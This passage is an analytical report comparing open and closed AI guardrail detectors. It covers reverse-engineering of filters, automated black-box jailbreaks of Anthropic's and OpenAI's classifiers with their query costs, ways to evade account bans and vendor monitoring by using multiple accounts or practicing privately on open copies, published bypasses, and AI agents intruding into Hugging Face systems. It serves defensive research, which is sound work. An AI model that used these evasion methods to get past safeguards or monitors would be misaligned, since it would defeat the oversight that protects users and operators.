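A vendor that hosts its detector doesn't hand out the program or the weights, but the detector's answers still reveal something about its design. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to approximate the filtering rules of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, spending less than $85 in fees on each. They measured how well the copies imitated the originals, but not whether the copies made later attacks on the originals easier.

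The copies also matched the original systems less closely than the paper's summary suggests. The reported match of more than 92% comes from multiple-choice questions about ethics. On the jailbreak test, three automatic judges all rated the copies' answers as more harmful than the originals'. An attacker who practiced on such a copy would find some messages that work on the copy but are blocked by the real filter.

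An imitation also doesn't give the attacker the original weights. These can stay secret for as long as the vendor prevents leaks and theft, so they are the most durable secret a hosted defense has. Without the weights, attackers can't run white-box attacks on the model itself, but the tests of SecAlign showed that attackers who can query a model freely may not need them.

Withholding the weights also prevents an attacker from running the detector privately, so they have to search for a working message on the vendor's own service. This may be the more valuable effect.

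### Attacks that the operator can see

In November 2025, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute attacked two leading closed detectors that screen for help with biological weapons. The detectors were Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the input classifier that guarded OpenAI's GPT-5. They had black-box access and learned only whether the detector had flagged each attempt.

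*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack that defeated detectors from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's detector, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. These prices exclude the months the researchers spent developing the attack, but someone who already had it could easily afford to run it.

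The attack would be much harder to hide because it set off a great many flags. Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they think repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. They recommend that operators look for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as judging each one separately.

An attack on a downloadable detector such as Prompt Guard 2 leaves no such trail. At 100 messages a second on a private computer, 660,000 attempts would take less than two hours. The company whose mail assistant uses that detector sees nothing until the attacker sends a message that gets past the detector. The attacker may still need to try the message on the assistant, since the model behind the detector might ignore the planted instruction.

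The table compares three ways of supplying a detector.

| How customers get the detector | Can an attacker learn the design? | Can an attacker get the weights? | Who can see the attacker practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | Yes, immediately | Yes | Nobody |
| Closed, on customers' machines | Yes, with a copy and time to analyze it | Yes, with a copy | Nobody, once the attacker has a copy |
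| Closed, on the vendor's servers | Partly, from its answers | Only through a leak or theft | The vendor |

A vendor that sees the attempts can count and limit them, and ban the accounts responsible. Suppose an attack needs 660,000 queries, half of which raise a flag. If the vendor closes an account after ten flags, the attacker needs 33,000 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts would cost $33,000, a hundred times what the queries cost in the test on Anthropic's detector. If the vendor waits for 1,000 flags, the attacker needs only 330 accounts, which would cost $330.

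A strict limit can also close honest customers' accounts. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about ten of every 1,000 harmless messages, which is enough under the stricter rule. A vendor can reduce this problem by considering the share of messages flagged, or by checking whether the flagged messages are small variations on one another.

Banning accounts works better against jailbreaks, where the account holder is the attacker, than against prompt injection. When a mail assistant sends a stranger's message to a hosted detector, the account belongs to the intended victim, and banning customers for receiving attacks would make the product useless. The vendor or the assistant's owner has to limit the sender instead. The vendor also has to recognize attackers who become customers to practice against the detector, and they may look much like a company under heavy attack or a security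 team testing its own assistant.

The vendor can also update the detector based on the failed attempts it sees, before one succeeds. Yao and colleagues suggest similar measures against imitation: watching for patterns of probing, withholding or blurring answers to suspicious queries, and changing the filtering policy over time.

A vendor could publish a full description of its hosted detector and still count queries, limit them and ban users. It would lose that control, and the ability to watch attackers, if it released something they could run in private, such as the weights. Keeping the description secret as well may slow attackers further.

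### Attackers who stay out of view

The Institute's test doesn't show how well this protection works in practice, because nobody tried to stop the attack. Davies and colleagues predict that Anthropic or OpenAI would have banned ordinary accounts in time, which is reasonable but untested. A vendor that records flags without acting on them gets little benefit from hosting.

If an attacker can use many accounts, limits on each account only make an attack more expensive, as does Kaneko and Baldwin's minimum number of queries. To do better, the vendor has to identify accounts controlled by the same person, perhaps by comparing payment details or messages. This is harder when customers such as hospitals or banks have legitimate reasons to forbid the vendor to keep their messages, because the vendor then has fewer messages to compare.

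Attackers can do part of their practice on a similar open detector. If it has the same weaknesses, they can search for attacks there and send only the best candidates to the hosted service. Hackett and colleagues found that guidance from an open detector helped only a little, but their attackers could also query the closed one freely. The important measure would be how many queries visible to the host this practice saves. If it cut 660,000 queries to a few hundred, the attack might look like ordinary use.

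When customers host a closed detector themselves, the vendor can no longer see attempts to attack it. Each customer can watch attempts on its own assistant, but neither of them can see what someone does with a stolen or purchased copy. Customers often have a good reason to accept this, because some cannot send confidential mail to an outside vendor.

When customers host a defense themselves, repairs can also take longer to reach them, as happened at Cylance, where the vendor's own servers got the fix first. Some products avoid part of the problem by running some checks on the customer's machine and others on the vendor's servers. Chester notes that on-machine detection provides only a fraction of the benefit of the products SpecterOps studied, because they also send information to the vendor for remote analysis. An attacker who has reverse-engineered the installed part of such a product can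 still run into checks that exist only on the vendor's servers.

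## Are published defenses broken sooner in practice?

Vendors can watch attackers practice against a detector they host, but not against one whose weights they have published. If this makes much difference, published defenses should fail sooner than closed ones in real use. Nobody has collected enough dated failures of AI defenses to check. There is far more data on ordinary software, but it covers program flaws, which usually have a catalog number, a publication date and a patch. A detector's failure to recognize a reworded message seldom has any of these.

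### Attacks on known flaws in open and closed programs

In 2010, Sam Ransbotham of Boston College compared attacks on open and closed software using alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of attack. LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reported that the data covered two years and 400 million alerts from 960 clients of SecureWorks, a security company. Ransbotham linked the alerts to the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of published flaws, and classified the affected products by hand as open or closed. Attackers tried to exploit flaws in open source software about three days sooner than flaws in closed software, and the attacks eventually spread about 50% further.

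The study measures how quickly attackers exploit known flaws. A program with a few flaws that attackers exploit quickly may be safer than one with many that they exploit slowly, and Ransbotham did not conclude that open source is less secure. Xakep (2010), a Russian computer magazine, listed his reasons. Reviewers may catch more flaws in open programs before release. The flaws that remain may be less important, or the programs may do things that make them easier to attack. Readable code also helps the people who write patches.

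In a mailing-list message, *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, Aitel (2010) argued that better analysis would probably contradict the study's result. A single heavily attacked flaw in WordPress, an open source program for running websites, could skew the comparison. Microsoft also released patches in bundles, so an attacker had reason to exploit only one flaw in each bundle, and the rest counted as closed-source flaws that nobody attacked. Both effects would make open source look worse than it was. Aitel also objected that the study ignored attacks on flaws that were not yet public, an omission that could favor either side, depending on which kind of software suffered more of them.

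Another of Ransbotham's results is more relevant to AI defenses. A signature is a pattern that an intrusion detection system uses to recognize attacks on a particular flaw. When a signature was available, attackers exploited the flaw more often, sooner and more widely. Ransbotham suggested that attackers were studying the signatures to learn about the flaws, in which case distributing a defense helped them. But these systems mostly detect attacks for which they have a signature, so a new signature can increase the number of recorded attacks even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

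Ransbotham returned to the question in 2016 in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, again with two years of alerts. No newer study seems to compare attacks on open and closed programs as directly.

### Disclosure and repair in 17 programs

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared how often people published flaws in eight open and nine closed programs, and whether vendors patched them. He used the National Vulnerability Database up to January 2009 and patch records he collected by hand. The table shows the four types of program for which he had one open and one closed example. The "days" columns give the average time between published flaws, and the "unpatched" columns give the share of flaws for which he found no patch.

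| Type | Closed program | Days | Unpatched | Open program | Days | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7 | 13.3 | 66% | Firefox 2 | 5.2 | 20% |
| Email | Outlook Express 6 | 120.7 | 65% | Thunderbird 1 | 13.8 | 5% |
| Web server | IIS 5 | 40.9 | 48% | Apache 2 | 40.6 | 26% |
| Office | Microsoft Office 2003 | 19.2 | 4% | OpenOffice 2 | 63.2 | 21% |

People published flaws in Firefox, which is open source, more than twice as often as in Internet Explorer, which is closed. For office software, they published flaws in the closed program more often, and for the two web servers the rates were about the same. Frequent disclosures can mean that the code is poor or that many people are examining it. Schryen warned against ranking programs by this measure because he lacked reliable figures for their size and popularity.

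Across all 17 programs, the median share of unpatched flaws was 17.6% for open programs and 30.4% for closed ones. Microsoft made six of the nine closed programs, including those with the worst records, so the comparison is partly between Microsoft and everyone else. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the source code is open. He did not compare how long patches took, because the database's dates could lag behind the real disclosures by an unknown amount.

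The flaws in closed programs also looked more severe. Their typical score was 6.8 out of 10, against 5.7 for open programs (*p* = 0.11), and the share of highly severe flaws was 46% against 30% (*p* = 0.06). Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 17 programs, even a fairly large real difference could fail to reach significance. Schryen's results therefore neither establish nor rule out a difference between open and closed software.

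*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) used up to a decade of data on popular open and closed programs to study the time from a program's release to its first publicly known flaw. This is the nearest equivalent to the time before someone first breaks a new detector. The study found that factors outside the software affected this time much more than the software itself did. How soon a detector is first broken may likewise depend more on who tries to break it than on how good it is.

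### What newer records can and cannot measure

Public records of attacks have grown since then, but they are often wrong about when an attack began. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was only the day a catalog listed the flaw. More than a thousand dates fell on days when someone added a large batch to a catalog or database, often years after the attacks started. In an earlier version of the data, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published a method of attack.

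Errors this large would hide a three-day difference like the one Ransbotham found. Ransbotham's alerts were direct observations of attacks, but fewer than a quarter of the flaws in the newer data have a date from direct observation by a decoy machine or similar sensor.

Counts of attacked flaws don't show relative risk without the number of flaws that attackers could have used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reported 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, of which 129 were in open source software. Another 163 were in website management systems, which were counted separately although WordPress and many of its rivals are open source. Red Hat, which sells open source software, reported that in 2024 attackers were known to have exploited 11 of more than 4,200 open source flaws that affected its products, or 0.26%.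 But there is no equivalent rate for a similar set of closed programs.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tested whether publishing more flaws leads to more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The US companies more than doubled the number of flaws they published, relative to Chinese technology companies without access, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4%, roughly the drop that the larger total alone would produce.

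Mosk did not compare open with closed software, and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules. Still, the result suggests that publishing flaws need not help attackers when defenders find them first and can fix them. Vendors in the study repaired flaws as quickly as before, despite the increase, but makers of detectors could not count on such quick repairs.

### From release to first public break

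A comparable record for AI defenses would have to include when attackers could first access each defense and when someone first broke it in public. Few defenses have both dates.

Meta released its first Prompt Guard with its Llama 3.1 models, which the license in Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* (2024) dates to July 23, 2024. Six days later, after what it called a preliminary audit, the security company Robust Intelligence published a way to bypass the classifier in *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024). SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* reported a 99.8% success rate and said the flaw had already appeared on a public Llama page the week before, so it was public within five days of the release.

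Publication helped the researchers find this flaw. According to SC Media, they found it by comparing Prompt Guard with the Microsoft model Meta had built it from, which they could do because they had the weights of both. But the attack was simple, and people with only black-box access might have found it by trial and error.

OpenAI's open source Guardrails toolkit was broken within four days of its release on October 6, 2025. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025) reported that a simple technique had defeated both its jailbreak detector and its prompt-injection detector without raising an alert. McCauley and Schulz work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company, and their article is also the source for the release date. Both detectors use a language model to judge the text, and McCauley and Schulz argued that a judge of the same type as the model it protects can be fooled by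 the same attack. Keeping the code secret would not have removed that weakness.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a public challenge for a version of its closed Constitutional Classifiers. Contestants had black-box access and tried to get harmful answers to eight questions, with a cash prize for a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all eight. Davies and colleagues report that contestants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations over seven days. Four people got answers to all eight questions, and contestants found only one universal jailbreak.

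| Defense | Availability | Open to attackers from | First public break | Days | Tester and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Open weights | July 23, 2024 | July 29, 2024 | 6 | Robust Intelligence, white-box | 99.8% success |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Open source | October 6, 2025 | October 10, 2025 | 4 | HiddenLayer, public code | Both detectors defeated |
| Constitutional Classifiers (challenge version) | Closed | February 2025 | During the challenge | 7 or fewer | Contestants, black-box | One universal jailbreak |

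The three defenses lasted about the same number of days, but breaking them took very different amounts of effort. If McCauley and Schulz worked alone and started on the day of release, they spent at most eight working days between them. Anthropic's contestants spent the equivalent of more than 460 working days. Much of that work was probably duplicated or unskilled, and a universal jailbreak is a harder goal, so the ratio is weak evidence about secrecy itself.

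Other closed defenses have failed publicly, but with no usable starting date. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and files. An email from a stranger could make the assistant leak data, despite a Microsoft filter meant to catch planted instructions. The date that version of the filter went into service isn't public, so nobody outside Microsoft can say how long it lasted.

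The same problem affects the closed detectors that Davies and colleagues defeated. They attacked OpenAI's on November 6 and 7, 2025, and Anthropic's as it stood on November 27, but published the results in 2026. Either company could have changed its detector shortly before the test. People had already found a few breaks of Anthropic's classifiers by hand. Davies and colleagues' break was the first by a fully automated black-box method that Anthropic knew of.

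It is easier to find out when an open model was released than who broke it first. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025, and the AI agents in *Claudini* found ways to defeat it in 2026, but someone else may have done so earlier without publishing. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses, most of them also public, but they measured success rates, not time since release.

### Which way the biases run

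Researchers tend to test the defenses they can download, which makes open defenses look weaker. They can start on an open detector the day it appears, without a contract or permission. Mosk found that researchers shift their attention as opportunities change. After the selected companies gained access to Mythos, outside researchers who had worked only on those companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Reported flaws can therefore rise simply because more people have started looking.

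Failures of closed defenses often go unreported, which makes these defenses look stronger than they are. A customer who finds a failure may have agreed to keep quiet, and a vendor can repair its servers without telling anyone. Criminals don't report their successes against either kind of defense, and those who practice on a downloaded detector leave no record. Some early breaks of open defenses therefore go unreported too, which makes open defenses also look stronger than they are.

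Prize money attracts more attackers, which shortens the time to a break. Only the closed defense in the table had a prize, so this bias makes closed defenses look weaker. Publicity has a similar effect on well-known products. Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer both sold AI security services, and breaking a new release from Meta or OpenAI was good advertising. Both releases were open, so this bias makes open defenses look weaker.

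This comparison also makes open defenses look weaker because it uses a looser definition of a break for them. Robust Intelligence showed that Prompt Guard labeled malicious messages as harmless, but an attacker would still need the model behind it to follow them. Contestants in Anthropic's challenge had to get more than one harmful answer from the whole system. If one had been enough, they would probably have broken it sooner.

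*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* shows how much depends on the definition of "broken". The layered defenses with a worst severity score of 0.10 still leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks. They count as broken if any leak is enough, but not under the paper's threshold of 0.9 for a critical leak.

A list of broken defenses also leaves out those that nobody has broken, which makes defenses look shorter-lived than they are. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an example from ordinary software, in which 3,164 of 75,807 catalogued flaws had public attack code, and for half of those the code appeared within two days. Someone who looked only at the 3,164 would think that attackers usually have a method within days, but about 96% of the flaws had no public attack code. This bias may be worse for open AI defenses, because nobody has bothered to attack many of the obscure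 ones.

Finally, the defenses differ in more than availability. Anthropic's classifiers protect a major commercial model against requests for help with weapons, while Prompt Guard is a small detector that Meta gave away. If companies spend more on the defenses they keep closed, closed defenses will last longer for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

### A study that could answer the question

A fair test would compare detectors that differ only in whether their internals are public. An institute could train 100 detectors, pair those with similar scores on a private test, and toss a coin to decide which of each pair to publish. It would run both as hosted services that use the same threshold and return the same kind of answer. The coin toss would avoid the bias that could arise if vendors chose to publish their weaker detectors and keep their best ones closed.

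In a fair comparison, attackers would put equal effort into breaking open and closed detectors, for equal prizes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* comes close to equalizing effort, although it doesn't compare open with closed defenses. The same AI attacker, with black-box access, made ten attempts per round against each defense until it caused a critical leak or reached 500 rounds. A screen on incoming text failed after 39 rounds, written security rules after 49, delimiters after 84, an instruction hierarchy after 247 and repeated rules after 277. In each case, scores stayed near zero for long stretches, then jumped suddenly.

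The experiment also has two flaws that later tests should avoid. Each of the five defenses that failed seems to have faced only one long campaign, so the difference between 39 and 49 rounds may be chance. A filter on the model's output survived all 500 rounds, but both the filter and most of the scoring looked for exact matches with the secret text, so the test was poorly suited to detecting the filter's failures.

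The study would need one definition of a break, and someone other than the attacker would have to confirm that each break met it. For example, a method might count as a break only if it got at least half of 100 unseen malicious messages past the detector, made the agent carry out the planted instructions, and worked again the next day. Also recording when the first message succeeded would show whether secrecy delays the first evasion, a reliable break, or both.

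The results should take the form of survival curves, which show the share of defenses still unbroken after a given amount of effort. Medical researchers use them to follow patients, and security researchers have adopted the method. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) describes earlier work that applied it to the 75,807 software flaws, with the publication of attack code in the role of a patient's death. The usual estimate is

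*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ),

where the product covers each time up to *t* at which something broke, *d*ᵢ is the number of defenses that broke at that time, and *n*ᵢ is the number still under attack just before it.

Suppose attackers break five of the 50 published detectors after 10 hours of work, which leaves 90% unbroken. At 15 hours the institute withdraws five others that are still unbroken, and at 20 hours attackers break ten of the remaining 40. The estimated share still unbroken at 20 hours is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%. Counting the withdrawn detectors as broken would have given 60%. The calculation also includes detectors still unbroken at the end, which a list of known breaks omits.

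The time taken to break half of the closed detectors, divided by the time taken to break half of the published ones, would also give a field estimate of Anderson's λ.

A study comparing published and unpublished detectors has to be large. If publication doubles the rate at which attackers break detectors, a study with equal groups and the usual 5% significance test needs about 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)², or 65, breaks to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would need more if many of the detectors shared a weakness, because one discovery could then break several at once.

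Supporters of openness mainly expect it to improve defenses over time, which hours of attack would not measure. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune (2025) that sharing how defenses work may cause "short-term pain" but produces robust defenses in the long run. To test this, the institute would have to continue for a year or more, let outsiders report weaknesses, and repair the detectors. It would also have to record how much of the time each detector had a known break, because a published one might fail first but spend less of the year broken.

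## Do open defenses get more scrutiny, faster repair and wider use?

Supporters of openness expect outsiders to examine a published defense, its maker to repair it sooner, and more people to use it. Any of these can happen without the others. Outsiders may find a detector's weaknesses in days while its maker takes months to fix them, and people may keep using a version long after someone has broken it.

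### What outsiders can test without permission

Mozilla.ai, a company that builds open source AI tools, tested ten downloadable prompt-injection detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* It used 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables from a public benchmark, all containing planted instructions, and 11,248 harmless prompts from another dataset. It reported each detector's recall (the share of attacks it caught) and precision (the share of its alarms that were correct).

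The false alarm rate follows from these figures. PIGuard caught 96% of the emails, or 10,800. Its precision was 79%, so it must also have raised about 2,870 false alarms, or 26% of the harmless prompts. The table gives the same calculation for six of the detectors.

| Detector | Malicious emails caught | Malicious tables caught | Harmless prompts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | 56% |
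| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | 6% |
| Pangolin | 67% | 77% | 32% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 58% | 4% | 25% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | 1% |

Two Jasper detectors behaved much like Deepset's, and two other Protect AI models caught less than a fifth of the emails and almost none of the tables. Mozilla.ai judged PIGuard the best of the ten. But at PIGuard's rate of false alarms, a mail assistant that receives 200 harmless messages a day would block about 50 of them. Nasr and colleagues, who like Mozilla.ai didn't need the maker's help, found the same weakness when PIGuard roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks an agent completed.

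The test included no harmless emails or tables, so a detector that flagged every email and table would have earned a perfect score. The results don't measure how often these detectors would block ordinary mail.

Mozilla.ai also tested whether two open models that judge other models' work could recognize faulty tool calls by an agent. Neither model was built for this task, and they were unreliable on 13,054 examples. One of them, FlowJudge, often gave different results when run again on the same examples. Agreement between its runs was about 0.26, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, FlowJudge wrote that a call met every condition and then marked it down for failing one.

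Testers could run much of this evaluation on a closed service too, if they paid for the queries and the terms allowed it. Hackett and colleagues tested Microsoft's detector this way. Downloading a detector removes the fees and query limits, and it lets testers keep the same version. Anyone can rerun Mozilla.ai's published code on the same weights, whereas a vendor may have changed a hosted detector since the last test. Prospective users can also run their own checks. The security team at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, tested Meta's LlamaFirewall while planning AI tools for its developers and got past it, according to Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025).

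### Why Meta released a hardened model

Withheld weights obstruct research on hardened models more than research on detectors. OpenAI and Google had trained commercial models to resist planted instructions but did not share the weights or the training data. According to *Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), other researchers therefore could not reproduce these defenses to compare new ones with them on equal terms, nor could they try attacks that require the weights.

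The researchers, from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, therefore released two hardened models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the code and training recipe. They called the models open source, but the license allowed only noncommercial research, so a company could study the models but not use them in a commercial mail assistant.

Outsiders did examine the larger model, and it was defeated by Nasr and colleagues and by the AI agents in *Claudini*. In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues cite the Nasr group's attack and accept that their model can't resist strong adaptive attacks. They also point to two newer defenses from open research, SecPO and SecOPD, but Chen worked on both, so this case is clearer evidence that publication attracted outside attackers than that it attracted outside defenders.

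The hardened model completed 84.5% of its ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 59.8% for the Llama model it came from, although nobody had trained it to be more capable. In the logs, the original often failed to make a usable tool call or repeated the same calls. Chen and colleagues, who made the hardened model, could not determine why hardening stopped these failures. The weights and the last stage of training were public, but the researchers did not know the details of Llama's earlier training. They put the logs in AgentDojo's public repository so that others could investigate.

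### Contests for closed systems

Companies can also get outsiders to test a closed system by inviting them, paying for reports of flaws or holding a contest. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a prompt-injection contest against 13 leading models. It designed the contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks and defeated every model at least once. *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) reports that Gray Swan opened another prompt-injection challenge that month, with $300,000 on offer. That is 15 times the prize money in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

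In Park and Park's model, honest researchers avoid closed systems because examining them costs more than it pays. Prizes address this problem, so a closed model can attract far more testing than an obscure open detector. NIST, the US standards agency, considers prize contests a unique way to assess how well AI systems withstand adversaries.

But the organizers decide which systems people may attack, when the contest ends and what the public learns. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan kept the models anonymous, so contestants could not warn users of a particular product. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper on the 13-model contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Working with the makers gives researchers better access but also gives the makers some influence over how the results are presented. And a contest that pays for successful attacks doesn't measure how often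 a defense blocks harmless messages, which was the most useful finding about PIGuard.

When a company publishes the attacks from a security contest, other developers can use them to test their own defenses. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest from December 2024 to February 2025 in which people attacked specific defenses. Microsoft and its collaborators then released the attacks as a public dataset, *LLMail-Inject* (2025).

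### Nine months to a new Prompt Guard

When Meta released its first Prompt Guard detector in July 2024, it warned that attackers could use the public model to write inputs that would fool the detector. Meta still thought it was worth using, because less motivated attackers tend to use common techniques that are easy to detect. An attacker would also have to fool the model that the detector protects.

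Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, told Meta about the bypass it had found within days of the release and suggested countermeasures. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, classed the flaw as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

Cisco wrote that Meta had fixed the problem, but gave no date. Meta released the next version of the detector, Prompt Guard 2, on April 29, 2025, nine months after the bypass became public. Careful users could have protected themselves sooner, for example by cleaning up suspicious text before passing it to the detector.

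For the new version, Meta changed how the detector prepares text, used more training data and adjusted the training method to reduce false alarms. In Meta's own test on AgentDojo, the new version prevented 81.2% of attacks, up from 67.6% for the first. The published bypass probably influenced the design, since one of the changes directly addresses that kind of manipulation. Openness led to a useful report, which seems to have slowly led to a better detector.

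Training takes too little computing time to explain the delay. Chen and colleagues hardened their 70-billion-parameter model in seven hours on eight chips, and Prompt Guard 2 is about 800 times smaller. It takes longer to collect suitable examples and check that the new model hasn't become worse at something else. Meta also designed Prompt Guard 2 to accompany its Llama 4 models, which came out the same month, so the repair may have waited for them. Meta invites people to report further weaknesses and says it will try to include improvements in future versions, but it doesn't commit to fixing the current one quickly.

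Retraining may also reduce a weakness without removing it. An adaptive white-box attack succeeded 54% of the time against a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the original SecAlign recipe and 47% against one trained with the improved recipe.

People who downloaded the first Prompt Guard had to replace it themselves. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* tells developers to migrate to the new version, which drops the label for embedded instructions. Meta had recommended using that label to screen material such as websites. Applications that relied on it need new code and lose a stricter check, so the new version isn't quite the drop-in replacement for all uses that Meta says it is.

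At least one other account on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, hosts a copy of the first detector along with Meta's *Model Card*. Someone who finds that copy may not learn that Meta has replaced the model.

### A gateway flaw that a few lines could fix

Docker MCP Gateway is a system-level defense that sits between an agent and its tools, and its source code is public. In 2026 an outside researcher, Jabr Al-Otaibi, found that a malicious tool package could take control of the computer running the gateway. The attack worked only if the user referred to the package or used a catalog that included it.

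The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, reported the flaw to Docker on May 20 and published its notice, *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026), five weeks later on June 24. CERT-RENATER, the security team of France's research network, rated the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 in an alert that also described the repair. The gateway now reads only descriptive information from a package's label and ignores anything there that would control how the package runs.

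This repair removes the cause of the problem. A reviewer can read the changed code and see that the forbidden settings no longer have any effect, however an attacker writes them, whereas nobody can check a retrained detector this way.

Users of the gateway also had a better chance of hearing about the repair. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) lists the flaw in a database for dependency scanning, in which software checks a project's components for known flaws. Developers whose projects include a vulnerable version can get an automatic warning, while those still using the first Prompt Guard have to notice Meta's advice to migrate.

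However, the case doesn't show that public code gets repaired faster than closed code. Agent Security Index lists the affected versions as 0.21.0 through 0.42.1, so the flaw survived many releases that anyone could have read. Closed vendors can also respond quickly, as BlackBerry did after the attack on Cylance. The time from report to repair seems to depend more on whether the flaw is in code or in a model, and on whether the vendor runs the defense itself, than on who can read the source. No public count shows how many gateway users have installed version 0.42.2, so it is unclear how long most of them remained exposed.

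### When the maker stops

An open license doesn't oblige anyone to make repairs. LLM Guard was one of the best-known open source toolkits for screening a model's inputs and outputs, with 35 scanners. Its maker, Protect AI, became part of Palo Alto Networks in 2025. The Agent Security Index recorded the project as archived and unmaintained on October 18, 2026, but Ben reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that its GitHub repository had already become read-only on July 9.

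Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a competing gateway and so has a reason to tell people to switch. But *LLM Guard*, Cankurt's review of the toolkit, also lists it as archived and reports that Protect AI says it no longer maintains the project or its models. The last release came out in May 2025, so users had gone 14 months without a new version when the repository closed.

The package still installs with a single command, so new users can set up an abandoned defense without noticing. Existing users will see no change. Nobody will retrain its detectors on new attacks, and if someone finds a flaw in the code or its many dependencies, users will have to fix it themselves. Researchers have also used Protect AI's detectors as a standard comparison, including in tests by Mozilla.ai, Hackett and colleagues, and Nasr and colleagues. Rebuff, another of the company's open detectors, had been abandoned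 in May 2025, according to API Evangelist.

LLM Guard's MIT license lets anyone copy the project and continue the work. At least one person has made a copy, LLM Guard Rails, but it is listed as "coming soon" on PyPI, the main catalog of Python packages, and the installation command given there installs the original. Ben warns that a copy without active maintenance is no better than the archived project. A company needs both permission to retrain detectors and people who can do it.

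A hosted detector stops protecting its customers when the vendor shuts it down, and they can't keep a copy. Ben mentions Humanloop, a hosted platform for building AI applications, which shut down after its team joined Anthropic. An archived open detector gives its users time to switch to another, but they may put off switching while it gets steadily worse at recognizing current attacks.

### What download counts can show

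Free software that runs without a contract should be easier to adopt, but the available figures don't show how many deployed agents use open defenses. The first Prompt Guard had 4,494,080 downloads over an unspecified period, according to a September 2026 record of Meta's page on Hugging Face. Prompt Guard 2 had 18,649 in one month, according to an April 2026 copy of its page.

If the larger download count covers the 26 months since the first version's release, the average is about 173,000 a month, nine times the monthly figure for the replacement, Prompt Guard 2. Many developers may never have migrated, or most of the downloads may have come before Prompt Guard 2 existed. If the count covers only a recent month, the old version is far more popular and the migration has largely failed.

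Neither number is a count of users. A test server that fetches the model every time it starts can produce thousands of downloads, while a bank that downloads the model once and copies it to 1,000 machines produces one. The page for the first version lists 31 public applications on Hugging Face that use it, but several have names that include "test", "demo" or "assignment", which suggests people were trying it out.

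Download counts also exclude people who use open weights through a hosting company. Groq charges $0.04 to run Meta's newer detector on a million tokens, or about 2,000 messages of 500 tokens each. Groq's customers never download the model, and Groq can see their queries much as the vendor of a closed detector would.

GitHub stars and product counts are also limited measures of use. LLM Guard had 3,200 stars on GitHub, but people use stars as bookmarks, and the stars remained after maintenance stopped. In October 2026, the Agent Security Index listed 83 tools and classed 37 of them as open source or as having an open source edition. The share was 79% among gateways and scanners for the Model Context Protocol and 31% among detectors and similar filters. These figures count each available product once, however many users it has.

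The claim that openness leads to wider use is plausible but untested, because there seems to be no survey of which defenses protect deployed agents. A useful survey would take a random sample of companies that run agents and record each defense, its version and whether it blocks messages or only logs them. It would also have to include closed services, whose vendors rarely publish customer numbers that outsiders can check.

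### The Hugging Face incident from the defenders' side

In July 2026, Hugging Face found that AI agents had broken into some of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that software using a language model to sort security alerts detected the intrusion. Staff then had to reconstruct the attackers' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

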